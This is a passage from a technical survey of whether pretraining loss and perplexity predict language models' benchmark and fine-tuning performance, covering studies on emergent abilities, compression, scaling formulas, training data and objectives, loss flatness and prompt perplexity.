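Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. This score improved before the loss reached the threshold, but they argue that the improvement did not show an ability to answer questions. If the four options are correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option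 0.25 has a score of 0.75, though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models did not reach one until the loss fell below the threshold.

This is good evidence that scoring alone does not explain the thresholds on exam questions. It does not show how much all-or-nothing scoring contributes on GSM8K, where answers are longer and the researchers did not report the same check.

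Du and colleagues propose defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size: it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. A threshold in loss then implies a threshold in size. With the number of training tokens fixed, they take the loss of a model with *N* parameters to be

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to data. If the ability appears at a loss of $\eta$, the model needs at least $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$ parameters. With made-up values of $L_\infty = 1.5$, $\eta = 2.2$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $N_0$ = 100 million, this comes to about 420 million. Training on more tokens also lowers loss, so a smaller model can cross the threshold by training for longer. This helps to explain how LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 on MMLU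 with less than a tenth as many parameters, although Du and colleagues also credit its better-filtered training data.

### Models from different developers

Comparisons within one family cannot show whether loss is useful for choosing among models from different developers, whose tokenizers and training data differ. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) covers 31 publicly available base models, of which 19 are general-purpose, nine are for code and three are for mathematics. The researchers measured bits per character, which is like bits per byte but counts characters instead of bytes. They used a sliding window and a context length of 1,900 tokens for every model.

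They chose a text to match each of three skills, taking the most recent material they could find so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

| Skill | Text for measuring bits per character | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | TriviaQA, HellaSwag, MMLU and two others |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
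| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH and two others |

The average score across all the tests had a Pearson correlation of −0.93 with average bits per character, and the correlation within each skill was about −0.95. A linear fit to bits per character predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Scores on single tests also correlated strongly with bits per character, at −0.95 for TriviaQA and −0.88 for HellaSwag. Most models scored above 80 percent on HellaSwag, which left little room to tell them apart.

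Bits per character predicts a benchmark score best when it is measured on text that matches the skill being tested. It had a much weaker relationship with mathematics scores when measured on web pages, and with knowledge scores when measured on code. Even a mild mismatch weakened the correlation. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. For a version of GSM8K in which the model solves each problem by writing a program, a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than either alone. The amount of text mattered less, since the correlation stopped improving at around 3 million characters.

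The study covers more than one model family, but its general-purpose models ranged from 6 to 72 billion parameters, so part of the correlation may reflect size. The typical error of 3 points is also too large to rank two models of similar quality. The study included only well-trained models, so it leaves out any still below a threshold, where the fitted line would be flat.

Three Qwen models from Alibaba scored higher in mathematics than their compression implied. The researchers found signs that these models had trained on questions from GSM8K and MATH, and excluded the models from the mathematics results. The DeepSeek-Coder models consistently scored higher in coding than their compression implied. The researchers suspected that these models had trained on data resembling the tests, but could not confirm it.

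### The shape of the relation for code

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, plotted newer code models in the same way and found no clear correlation. They suspected the tests were too narrow, since all involved completing Python code. They also thought the scores partly measured whether a model wrote its answer in the expected format.

Base models often write replies from which a testing program cannot extract any code, and these failures would otherwise be scored as an inability to program. To reduce this problem, Xuyang and colleagues briefly trained every model on the same 4,995 examples in the format of the tests, a step they call Format Annealing. They took the examples from sources the models had probably already seen, so that the training would teach little besides format, and stopped once about 1 percent of replies were empty.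 On one set of Python problems, the number of empty replies fell from 136 to 1 for StarCoder2-3B and from 55 to 2 for CodeGemma-2B.

They then tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. They measured bits per character on code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended. The logarithm of the combined score fell close to a straight line, with a Pearson correlation of −0.956:

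$$\ln(\text{score}) = a - b \times (\text{bits per character})$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. If a reduction of 0.05 multiplied it by 1.3, a model scoring 20 would go to 26, then 34, then 44, so the gains would grow as the model improved. Over a narrow range, such a curve looks almost straight, and Xuyang and colleagues think this is why the 2024 study found a linear relationship. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line. These errors are directly comparable only if both are on the same scale, because taking logarithms changes their size.

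The fit was worse for single skills than for the combined score. Code-repair scores were especially noisy because the test had few, difficult problems. Python scores followed the curve well but SQL scores did not, which the researchers attribute to training data dominated by Python. Scores on McEval, a multilingual test, hardly fitted the curve. Qwen models scored in single digits on it because they continued their answers with long stretches of repetition and noise. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that bits per character is promising for estimating coding ability but not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's score on a given test.

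### Predicting the score of a larger model

A developer would like to train small models, fit a curve, and read off the score of a model too expensive to train as an experiment. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of text. They proposed the formula

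$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Its terms are as follows:

- $\text{Err}$ is the average error rate over a set of tasks, meaning the share of answers that are wrong.
- $L$ is the loss on held-out text, in nats. Gadre and colleagues measured it on C4 by default.
- $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the formula approaches when the loss is very high.
- $k$ sets how far the error can fall below that ceiling.
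- $\gamma$ sets how strongly the error responds to a change in loss.

The researchers fit $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ separately for each training collection. With invented values of 0.85, 4 and 1, the error would be 0.65 at a loss of 3.0, 0.52 at 2.5 and 0.31 at 2.0. The second 0.5 drop in loss reduces the error more than the first.

Since perplexity is $e^L$, the formula can also be written as $\epsilon - k \times \text{perplexity}^{-\gamma}$. The ten-token example is the special case where $\epsilon = 1$, $k = 1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $L$ is the loss on the answer's tokens. Xuyang and colleagues' curve for code also has this form, because the logarithm of accuracy is linear in the loss when $\epsilon = 1$.

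To predict a large model's error, the researchers first estimated its loss from the amount of computation and the ratio of training tokens to parameters, then put that loss into the formula. The table compares their predictions with the results for a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 17 tasks where a much smaller model had already beaten chance by at least 10 points. The figures are errors relative to the true value, so a figure of 80 percent for a true error rate of 30 percent would mean a prediction of 6 or 54 percent.

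| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 79.58% | 28.96% | 15.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 25.73% | 5.21% | 14.39% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 81.96% | 26.06% | 16.55% |

The predictions for the average were very accurate, but those for individual tasks were often poor. Averaging helps because overestimates on some tasks can offset underestimates on others. The accuracy also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out the model with 1.4 billion parameters, their prediction for the RedPajama average was off by 10.64 percent instead of 0.05 percent. Training the models for the loss formula took about 100 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor, compared with about 1,000 hours for the error formula.

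### Where the formula fails

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Scores improved smoothly, as the formula predicts, on only 18 of them (39 percent). On some of the rest, scores fell as loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, scores were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

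Many of the 46 tasks were probably too hard for models of this size, which is why Gadre and colleagues restricted their main analysis to 17. A task also counts as a failure of the formula if its score stays flat and then jumps, even if models of every size jump at the same loss, as they did in Du and colleagues' experiments. The result is therefore stronger evidence against predicting scores with one simple formula than against the claim that models with equal loss perform alike. But a developer usually cares about particular tasks, and the formula failed on most of the 46.

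The choice of held-out text can also change the relationship. The 2025 study compares models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, measuring loss first on C4 and then on code in 100 programming languages.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both sets of models follow the same curve | C4 models score higher at a given loss |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama models score higher at a given loss | C4 models score higher at a given loss |

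The models and their scores were the same in both columns, and only the loss changed. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so models trained on it have a lower loss on code without being any better at HellaSwag. The constants in Gadre and colleagues' formula therefore apply only to one combination of training text, held-out text and task, which limits the formula's use when the training data or objective varies between models.

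The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on details of the testing. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and another project, which had trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Scores on Commonsense QA rose and fell with loss in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The two projects had used different prompts, architectures and numbers of answer options. Scores on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ showed no trend in the second project, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

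The hardest problem for extrapolation is a structural break, a point where the relationship between loss and task performance changes, so a curve fitted on one side does not hold on the other. Du and colleagues' data contain such a break. All 28 of their smaller models scored close to chance on MMLU, so a curve fitted to them would be flat at about 25 percent and would predict the same score for any larger model. But the three models that trained for longer began to improve once their loss fell below 2.2, and the smaller models' scores gave no indication of where that would happen. A curve fitted just after a break can instead predict scores that are too high, since a steep rise cannot continue as scores approach 100 percent.

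Small models pose another difficulty because their loss depends heavily on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In a 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues tried many settings at each model size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. With only 4 settings per size, they saw no regular relationship between size and loss, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into scores predicted from it. They still rely on the correspondence between perplexity and capability, but acknowledge that the capabilities at a given loss are often impossible to know in advance.

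### Tasks on which small models score zero

To get information from models that cannot yet do a task, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* replaces accuracy on GSM8K, TriviaQA and the coding test HumanEval with the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode the correct answer. This measure keeps improving while accuracy is still near zero, and it followed a single curve when plotted against held-out loss. It does not predict when the model will start to get answers right.

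*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts accuracy directly by giving models graded amounts of help with each question. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored almost nothing without it. The researchers found that help and model size affect accuracy in related ways, so they could fit both together and estimate a larger model's accuracy without help. They suggest that safety teams could use such estimates to anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities. The estimates are reliable only if help and size stay related in the same way for models larger than those in the fit.

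## Models of the same size trained on different data or objectives

When models share a corpus and differ only in size, a large gap in loss usually goes with a large gap in ability. A developer who has already chosen a size needs to know which training text, objective or settings give the best model. Differences in loss are smaller among models of the same size, and the model with the lowest loss may not be the best one.

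### Fifty models with one billion parameters

The most direct test is by Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They made 50 versions of a model with a billion parameters, training each version on 100 billion tokens. The versions differed in several ways:

- **Objective.** Some learned next-token prediction, some span corruption, and some prefix prediction, in which the model reads the start of a text and writes the rest. Four more objectives were mixtures of these. The researchers trained a model on each of the seven objectives at five learning rates, which accounts for 35 of the 50.
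- **Sources.** Ten models used other mixtures of the sources in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection. One mixture was entirely web pages, and another was three-quarters web pages and one-quarter code.
- **Labels and length.** The last five models had a label for the source at the start of each document, or used only documents of certain lengths, or both.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of the fifty models, they checked whether a signal available before fine-tuning predicted which model did better afterwards.

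The signals were ordinary perplexity on held-out text from the Pile, a collection drawn from many sources; span-corruption perplexity on the same text; and few-shot scores on each group of tasks. The researchers also trained a classifier on all five signals, using pairs drawn from 60 percent of the models, and tested it on pairs from the rest. Its figures are averages over 20 random splits.

| Signal | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
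|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Classifier using all five | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Ordinary perplexity was the worst signal for all three groups of tasks. The few-shot score on questions with a document was the best single signal overall, even for tasks that involve no document. When both were measured on the same splits, the classifier beat the few-shot score by about 7 points on two groups and matched it on the third.

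### Why perplexity did worse than a coin toss

Lower perplexity identified the better model in only 33 percent of the commonsense pairs, while guessing would be right in about half. Choosing the model with higher perplexity would have been right about two-thirds of the time, so something in these models' training must have both raised perplexity and improved the fine-tuned results. Perplexity also became less accurate as the gap between the two models' results widened, whereas noise would cause fewer errors at wider gaps.

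The 1,225 pairs come from only 50 models, so they are weaker evidence than 1,225 independent pairs would be. Two of the models also appear twice in the published results, with identical figures under different labels.

One cause is the training objective. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it favours models trained on it. The table compares the models trained at the highest learning rate. UL2 mixes prefix prediction with six kinds of span corruption, and UL2R is a simpler version with two. Zeng and colleagues report the inverse of perplexity, so a higher figure means better prediction.

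| Training objective | Inverse perplexity | Commonsense score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.388 | 70.9 |
| UL2R and next-token prediction | 0.385 | 73.6 |
| Prefix prediction | 0.382 | 73.6 |
| Span corruption and next-token prediction | 0.382 | 73.4 |
| UL2R | 0.379 | 74.3 |
| UL2 | 0.375 | 75.3 |
| Span corruption | 0.306 | 75.4 |

Ranking the models by perplexity almost exactly reverses their ranking by score. The model trained only on next-token prediction had the best perplexity and the lowest score, while the model trained only on span corruption had by far the worst perplexity and the highest score.

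But the objective cannot be the whole cause. The published results include 13 distinct models trained only on next-token prediction, the objective that perplexity measures. When these models are compared in pairs, leaving out ties, the one with lower perplexity did better in 22 of 75 pairs on commonsense, 37 of 75 on questions with a document, and 24 of 75 on questions from memory. That is no better than chance on questions with a document and well below chance on the other two. None of the 13 models had trained on span corruption, yet span-corruption perplexity gave more correct pairs on commonsense (55) and questions from memory (47), though fewer on questions with a document (33).

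The learning rate can also cause perplexity to worsen while task performance improves. For all seven objectives, the model trained at the highest rate had worse perplexity than the one trained at the lowest, but did better on all three groups of tasks. With prefix prediction, for example, raising the rate tenfold lowered the inverse perplexity from 0.394 to 0.382 and raised the commonsense score from 70.0 to 73.6.

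The training method may explain this reversal. The researchers call it continuous pretraining, which suggests that all 50 versions started from one existing model. The results fit this reading. A model trained only on span corruption should be very bad at predicting whole documents from left to right, but at the lowest learning rate the span-corruption model had an inverse perplexity of 0.377, close to the next-token model's 0.395. If the versions shared a starting point, a low learning rate would have left the span-corruption model nearly unchanged, preserving its good perplexity but limiting what it gained from the new training. Perplexity would then partly measure how little each model had changed, and a developer training models from scratch might not see the same reversal.

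Many developers want to choose between training texts, but perplexity and few-shot scores predict the better choice at rates closer to chance. Within each of two sets of six models, the models differ only in their mixture of sources. One set was trained on next-token prediction and the other on prefix prediction. Across the three groups of tasks, the model with the better perplexity also did better on the tasks in 36 of 86 pairs, and the model with the better few-shot score with a document did better in 53 of 89. In both sets, the model trained on the full SlimPajama mixture had the best perplexity but the lowest task score in five of six comparisons. A likely reason is that the Pile, like the full mixture, contains papers and technical discussions that the other mixtures left out. Predicting such text well improves perplexity on the Pile but may do little for commonsense questions.

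Some of the errors are also noise. On questions with a document, all 50 models scored between 46.6 and 49.0, so many pairs differed by a fraction of a point. The few-shot score and the classifier were close to chance on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps and about 90 percent accurate on the fifth with the largest. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest using the classifier to shortlist models. The best model was always among the seven or eight that the classifier ranked highest. But the classifier first needs fine-tuned results from about 30 models, so it is useful only to a developer with many versions to compare.

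### Korean models trained on one kind of text

Zeng and colleagues' corpora were all mixtures of similar web text, and data has a much larger effect when the corpora differ more. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), a group unconnected with the speech-recognition test described earlier, trained decoder-only models with 1.3 billion parameters on different parts of the corpus behind HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3.

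All the models used the same tokenizer, and the researchers measured perplexity on the same 70,000 documents from seven sources. Nearly all models trained on 150 billion tokens in total, so those with a smaller corpus went through it more than once. The few-shot tasks were judging film reviews, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and sorting headlines by topic. Always giving the most common label would score about 50 on the reviews and 8 on the headlines.

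| Training text | Perplexity | Film reviews | Questions on a passage | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 120 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Community sites | 171 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| Question-and-answer site | 188 | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Comments | 225 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 36.2 |
| Modu (five public datasets) | 226 | 69.9 | 30.2 | 43.3 |
| News | 235 | 50.7 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
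| Encyclopedias | 549 | 53.8 | 0.7 | 28.0 |

The model trained on blogs had the lowest perplexity of the single-source models and the best scores on all three tasks. Among the other single-source models, the one with lower perplexity did better in 23 of 45 pairwise comparisons across the three tasks, about what chance would give. The model trained on community sites had much lower perplexity than the one trained on Modu, but it answered 3 percent of the passage questions correctly, while the Modu model answered 30 percent.

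Training on a mixture of sources could also work far better than training on each one alone. A model trained on both the question-and-answer site and encyclopedias answered 42.1 percent of the passage questions, while a model trained on either source alone answered fewer than 5 percent. A model trained on community sites and news had lower perplexity than the model trained on this mixture (154 against 165) and was trained on five times as much distinct text, but it answered only 9.0 percent. Shin and colleagues think predicting varied text is like practising many tasks at once, which teaches a model to pick up a new task from examples.

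Small changes in perplexity could accompany large changes in score. Cutting the blog corpus from 150 billion to 27 billion tokens raised perplexity only from 152 to 166, but lowered the score on passage questions from 50.7 to 10.9.

Part of the problem is that the average perplexity covers seven sources. The news model had a perplexity of 60 on news and 1,543 on comments, so its average mostly reflects text it had never seen. Few-shot scores are also flawed because they depend on whether the model can use the examples. The news model scored 48.0 on headlines with no examples in the prompt and 14.4 with 70.

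The perplexity and few-shot scores of the model trained on all sources improved together over its 72,000 training steps. That run alone would not have shown that the relationship failed across corpora.

Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between the models. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, every model scored between 86.9 and 92.0 on film reviews and between 82.4 and 87.5 on headlines. The model trained on community sites and news scored 8.2 on headlines in few-shot testing and 86.4 after fine-tuning, almost the same as the model trained on everything. A poor few-shot score is therefore weak evidence that a model will do poorly after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues found few-shot scores more useful, but their models differed less in pretraining.

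### Earlier work on shape and architecture

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2021) had reported similar failures in *Scale Efficiently*, where the data and objective were fixed and the model design varied. They trained more than 200 versions of T5 on C4 with span corruption, then fine-tuned them on GLUE, the harder collection SuperGLUE, and SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. The pretraining losses are comparable because the models shared a tokenizer and an objective.

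Pretraining loss depended on the number of parameters and hardly at all on the model's shape, as Kaplan and others had found. After fine-tuning, shape mattered a great deal, and deep, narrow models performed best among models of the same size.

| Model | Parameters | Loss (nats) | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with 16 layers | 134 million | 1.825 | 78.7 |
| Small, with 32 encoder layers | 143 million | 1.897 | 79.8 |
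| XL, with 32 layers | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 85.4 |
| XXL | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 85.2 |

In both comparisons, the model with the higher loss scored slightly better, and in the second it had only a third as many parameters. The score differences are about a point or less, so they are better evidence that loss didn't distinguish the models than that it ranked them in the wrong order.

Tay and colleagues accept that loss can distinguish a very large model from a tiny one, but argue that developers usually compare models of similar size, where the overall trend helps little.

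The following year, many of the same researchers varied the architecture itself. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten designs, again on C4 with one tokenizer. Seven of them had between 738 and 800 million parameters:

| Design | How it differs from a standard Transformer | Loss (nats) | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
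| Mixture of softmaxes | Combines several output distributions | 1.56 | 79.7 |
| GLU-Transformer | Adds gates to some of the layers | 1.56 | 74.3 |
| Standard Transformer | – | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer | Shortens the text as it moves through the encoder | 1.69 | 67.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | Replaces attention in the encoder | 1.73 | 47.8 |
| Lightweight convolution | Combines nearby tokens | 1.76 | 65.6 |
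| Performer | Uses a cheaper approximation of attention | 2.16 | 52.4 |

In 17 of the 20 untied pairs, the model with the lower loss scored higher, so loss was a fairly good guide when the designs differed this much. However, models with similar losses could score very differently. The MLP-Mixer had a slightly lower loss than the convolutional model but scored 18 points lower. An MLP-Mixer with 2.9 billion parameters had the same loss as the standard Transformer above, 1.61, and scored 58.9, compared with the Transformer's 78.3. The GLU-Transformer's low score may be a fluke, since a version with a third of the parameters did slightly better.

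The researchers suggest that many SuperGLUE tasks require the encoder to relate two parts of the input, such as a question and a passage, and that some designs do this poorly. Span corruption is less demanding, because the words near a gap are often enough to fill it. A model can therefore reach a good loss without learning something the later task needs.

### Equal loss, unequal results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with exactly the same loss and design can perform differently on later tasks. Like Jumelet and Zuidema, they used artificial text so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They generated some of the text from random grammars and some by sampling from Meta's OPT model, then trained models on it until the models almost reached that loss.

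The models were masked models similar to BERT. To measure what they had learned, the researchers often used a linear probe, which keeps the model fixed and trains only a simple classifier on its internal representations. The tasks included identifying a hidden part of the grammar that had produced a sentence. They found three ways to get different results at the same loss:

1. **Training for longer.** Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.
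2. **Using a larger model.** Among models at the same loss, increasing the size raised accuracy by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three kinds of text.
3. **Changing the training method.** The researchers trained one model with an extra objective designed to harm its later performance. Its loss was 3.206 and the normal model's was 3.204, but it scored 83.1 percent on one task where the normal model scored 89.9.

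The researchers also tested a "lookup table" that represented each sentence internally as the list of correct probabilities for each hidden word. Its loss was the lowest possible, 3.196, but it scored only 71.2 percent on the same task. A model can therefore predict text as well as possible and still represent it in a form that is of little use to a simple classifier, because loss depends only on the output probabilities, while the later task also depends on the internal representations.

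Liu and colleagues explain the differences by how flat the loss is around a model's parameters. Many parameter settings reach the same minimum loss. At some of them, a small change to the parameters barely affects the loss, and at others it raises the loss sharply. They measure this with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in the direction of every parameter:

$$\text{Tr}(\nabla^2 L) = \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

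Moving a single parameter a distance $\delta$ from the minimum raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 when $h$ is 2 and by 0.1 when $h$ is 20.

Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to find the flatter settings because of noise. Each update uses a small random batch of text, so it pushes the parameters in a slightly wrong direction. In many other kinds of machine learning, this noise vanishes once the model fits its data perfectly. A language model's loss never reaches zero, because language is unpredictable, so the noise continues and slowly moves the parameters along the set of equally good settings towards flatter ones. They prove this for a simple training algorithm with a very small learning rate, assuming that the best settings form a smooth, connected surface.

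They then checked the prediction on their models. After the loss levelled off, the trace kept falling, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one kind of text and 4.0 on another. The deliberately harmed model had a trace of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for the normal one, and scored 50.2 percent on a third task, compared with 55.7 percent. As model size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent. Larger models can be flatter because a larger model can reproduce any smaller one and also has other possible settings.

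In all three cases, flatness and accuracy moved together, but this does not prove that flatness causes the better results. The experiments also used a different training algorithm from the one in the proof. For a very simple language of matching brackets, the researchers proved that the flattest solution counts opening and closing brackets, which is what the later task needs. Other solutions predict the hidden bracket equally well by using random features. The researchers did not extend this proof to real text, where models also remain well above the lowest possible loss.

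### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues found that training beyond the point where the loss settles helps, but Springer and colleagues found that training on more text can hurt. Their base model, OLMo-1B, improved on every task they tested as pretraining went on. But after they trained it to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed about as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Its response rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, was up to 3 percent lower than that of the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens.

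The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. When the researchers instead trained the model to handle images, its scores kept improving on image tasks but fell on some text tasks. They saw no decline in models with 7 billion parameters up to 3 trillion tokens, so in larger models any decline may begin much later.

The OLMo checkpoints all came from one run whose learning rate changed during training, so the learning rate could have caused the effect. To rule this out, the researchers trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise to the finished models' parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with more pretraining. As pretraining increased, the perplexity of the noisy models fell at first, because the gains from extra pretraining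 outweighed this growing sensitivity to noise, and then rose once they no longer did. With more noise, the rise began after less pretraining.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate similarly raised a model's perplexity on general web text more when pretraining had been longer. Choosing the best learning rate for each model did not always help. A low rate preserves what the model learned in pretraining but can stop it from learning the new task well.

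Springer and colleagues give a mathematical account using a small linear network, in which the loss is a squared error. The network learns features of the data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If the network has $d$ inputs, the noise has size $\gamma$, and the *n*th feature has strength $\sigma_n$, then learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

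Each new feature improves the network but also increases the damage that noise does. Once a new feature's strength $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, the added damage is larger than the improvement. For example, if $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.4 raises the noisy network's loss by at least 0.04. A network that stopped before learning this feature would have a lower loss after the noise is added, even though its loss without noise would be higher.

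Springer and colleagues argue that their results do not contradict Liu and colleagues', since pretraining on web text rarely reaches the point where the loss settles. In both explanations, a model does worse on later tasks when small changes to its parameters do a lot of damage. The loss does not show the changes in this sensitivity, which fell in Liu and colleagues' models, which had nothing left to learn from their text, and rose in Springer and colleagues' models, which were still learning.

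### Choosing a model at a fixed size

For a developer comparing models of equal size, perplexity is most useful for finding outright failures, such as the Performer or the Korean model trained only on encyclopedias. If the remaining models differ in training text, objective or learning rate, slightly lower perplexity is not a good reason to pick one. Choosing the model with higher perplexity would also be a mistake, because the reversal in Zeng and colleagues' models depended on how those models were made, and loss ranked most of the seven designs above correctly.

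The better test depends on how people will use the model. If they will put examples in the prompt, the developer should run few-shot tests on tasks close to the intended ones, because these scores varied widely between the Korean models and perplexity did not predict the differences. If the model will be fine-tuned, few-shot scores can help narrow a long list, but the developer still has to fine-tune the remaining candidates. With only three or four candidates, fine-tuning them all is simpler, more than once if possible, because gaps of less than a point may come from chance.

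Perplexity is still a sensible way to track a single pretraining run, but the last checkpoint may not be the best one to fine-tune. For a small model with very long pretraining, it is worth fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint as well.

Most of this evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the studies of training text used models with 1 to 1.3 billion. Nobody has run a similar comparison on models close to the size of the leading ones, where training 50 versions would be too expensive.

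## Surprisal on particular words and passages

Most of the tokens in a model's loss have little to do with any one task. Researchers have therefore measured surprisal on selected text, such as the wording of a prompt or the words in a long document that depend on much earlier passages. These narrower measures can predict performance when average surprisal over all tokens does not, but only if the selected text suits the task.

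### The wording of a prompt

Equivalent prompts can produce very different results. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that on AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, the largest OPT model scored 40.9 percent with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2 percent with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

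The researchers hypothesized that a model does better with wording that resembles its training text. Because that text is often unavailable, they used the prompt's perplexity as a substitute. For each task they collected between 4 and 13 handwritten prompts, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and translated the results into other languages and back, which gave about 100 to 180 prompts per task. They then combined each prompt with 1,000 examples from the task, without the correct answers, and averaged the perplexities.

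The table shows the Pearson correlation between a prompt's perplexity and the model's accuracy with that prompt, for OPT and the multilingual BLOOM. A negative value means that prompts with lower perplexity tended to give higher accuracy.

| Task | OPT (175 billion) | BLOOM (176 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
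| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

The correlation was strong for some tasks and absent for others. On a word-translation task, scored by the probability of the correct word instead of accuracy, the correlations for OPT were between −0.44 and −0.48 in all nine languages. The prompts differed only in the name of the language, so the nine results are not independent. Punctuation explains part of the result. Prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and worked better, and among those prompts alone the correlations weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38.

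Gonen and colleagues turned the finding into a method for choosing prompts, called SPELL:

1. Write a few prompts for the task.
2. Generate many more by paraphrasing and back-translation.
3. Rank them all by average perplexity on a sample of inputs.
4. Use the few with the lowest perplexity, for example three.

The three prompts chosen this way were on average 1.8 points more accurate than the handwritten ones for OPT and 2.3 points more accurate for BLOOM. Both models gained about 10 points on Newspop, but BLOOM lost 12.5 points on AG News and OPT did worse on three of the seven tasks.

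Perplexity also seems not to reflect differences in which prompts work best for each model. On average, OPT and BLOOM shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones. SPELL is therefore most useful when there are no labelled examples, because a developer with a few hundred can measure each prompt's accuracy directly.

### Familiar text and difficult tasks

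If familiar wording helps, a model might also do better on tasks whose text resembles its training data. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested this in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, using Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on the Pile, and two T5 models trained on C4. Their measures of similarity included the model's perplexity on the task's inputs, the frequencies of word pairs, and embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

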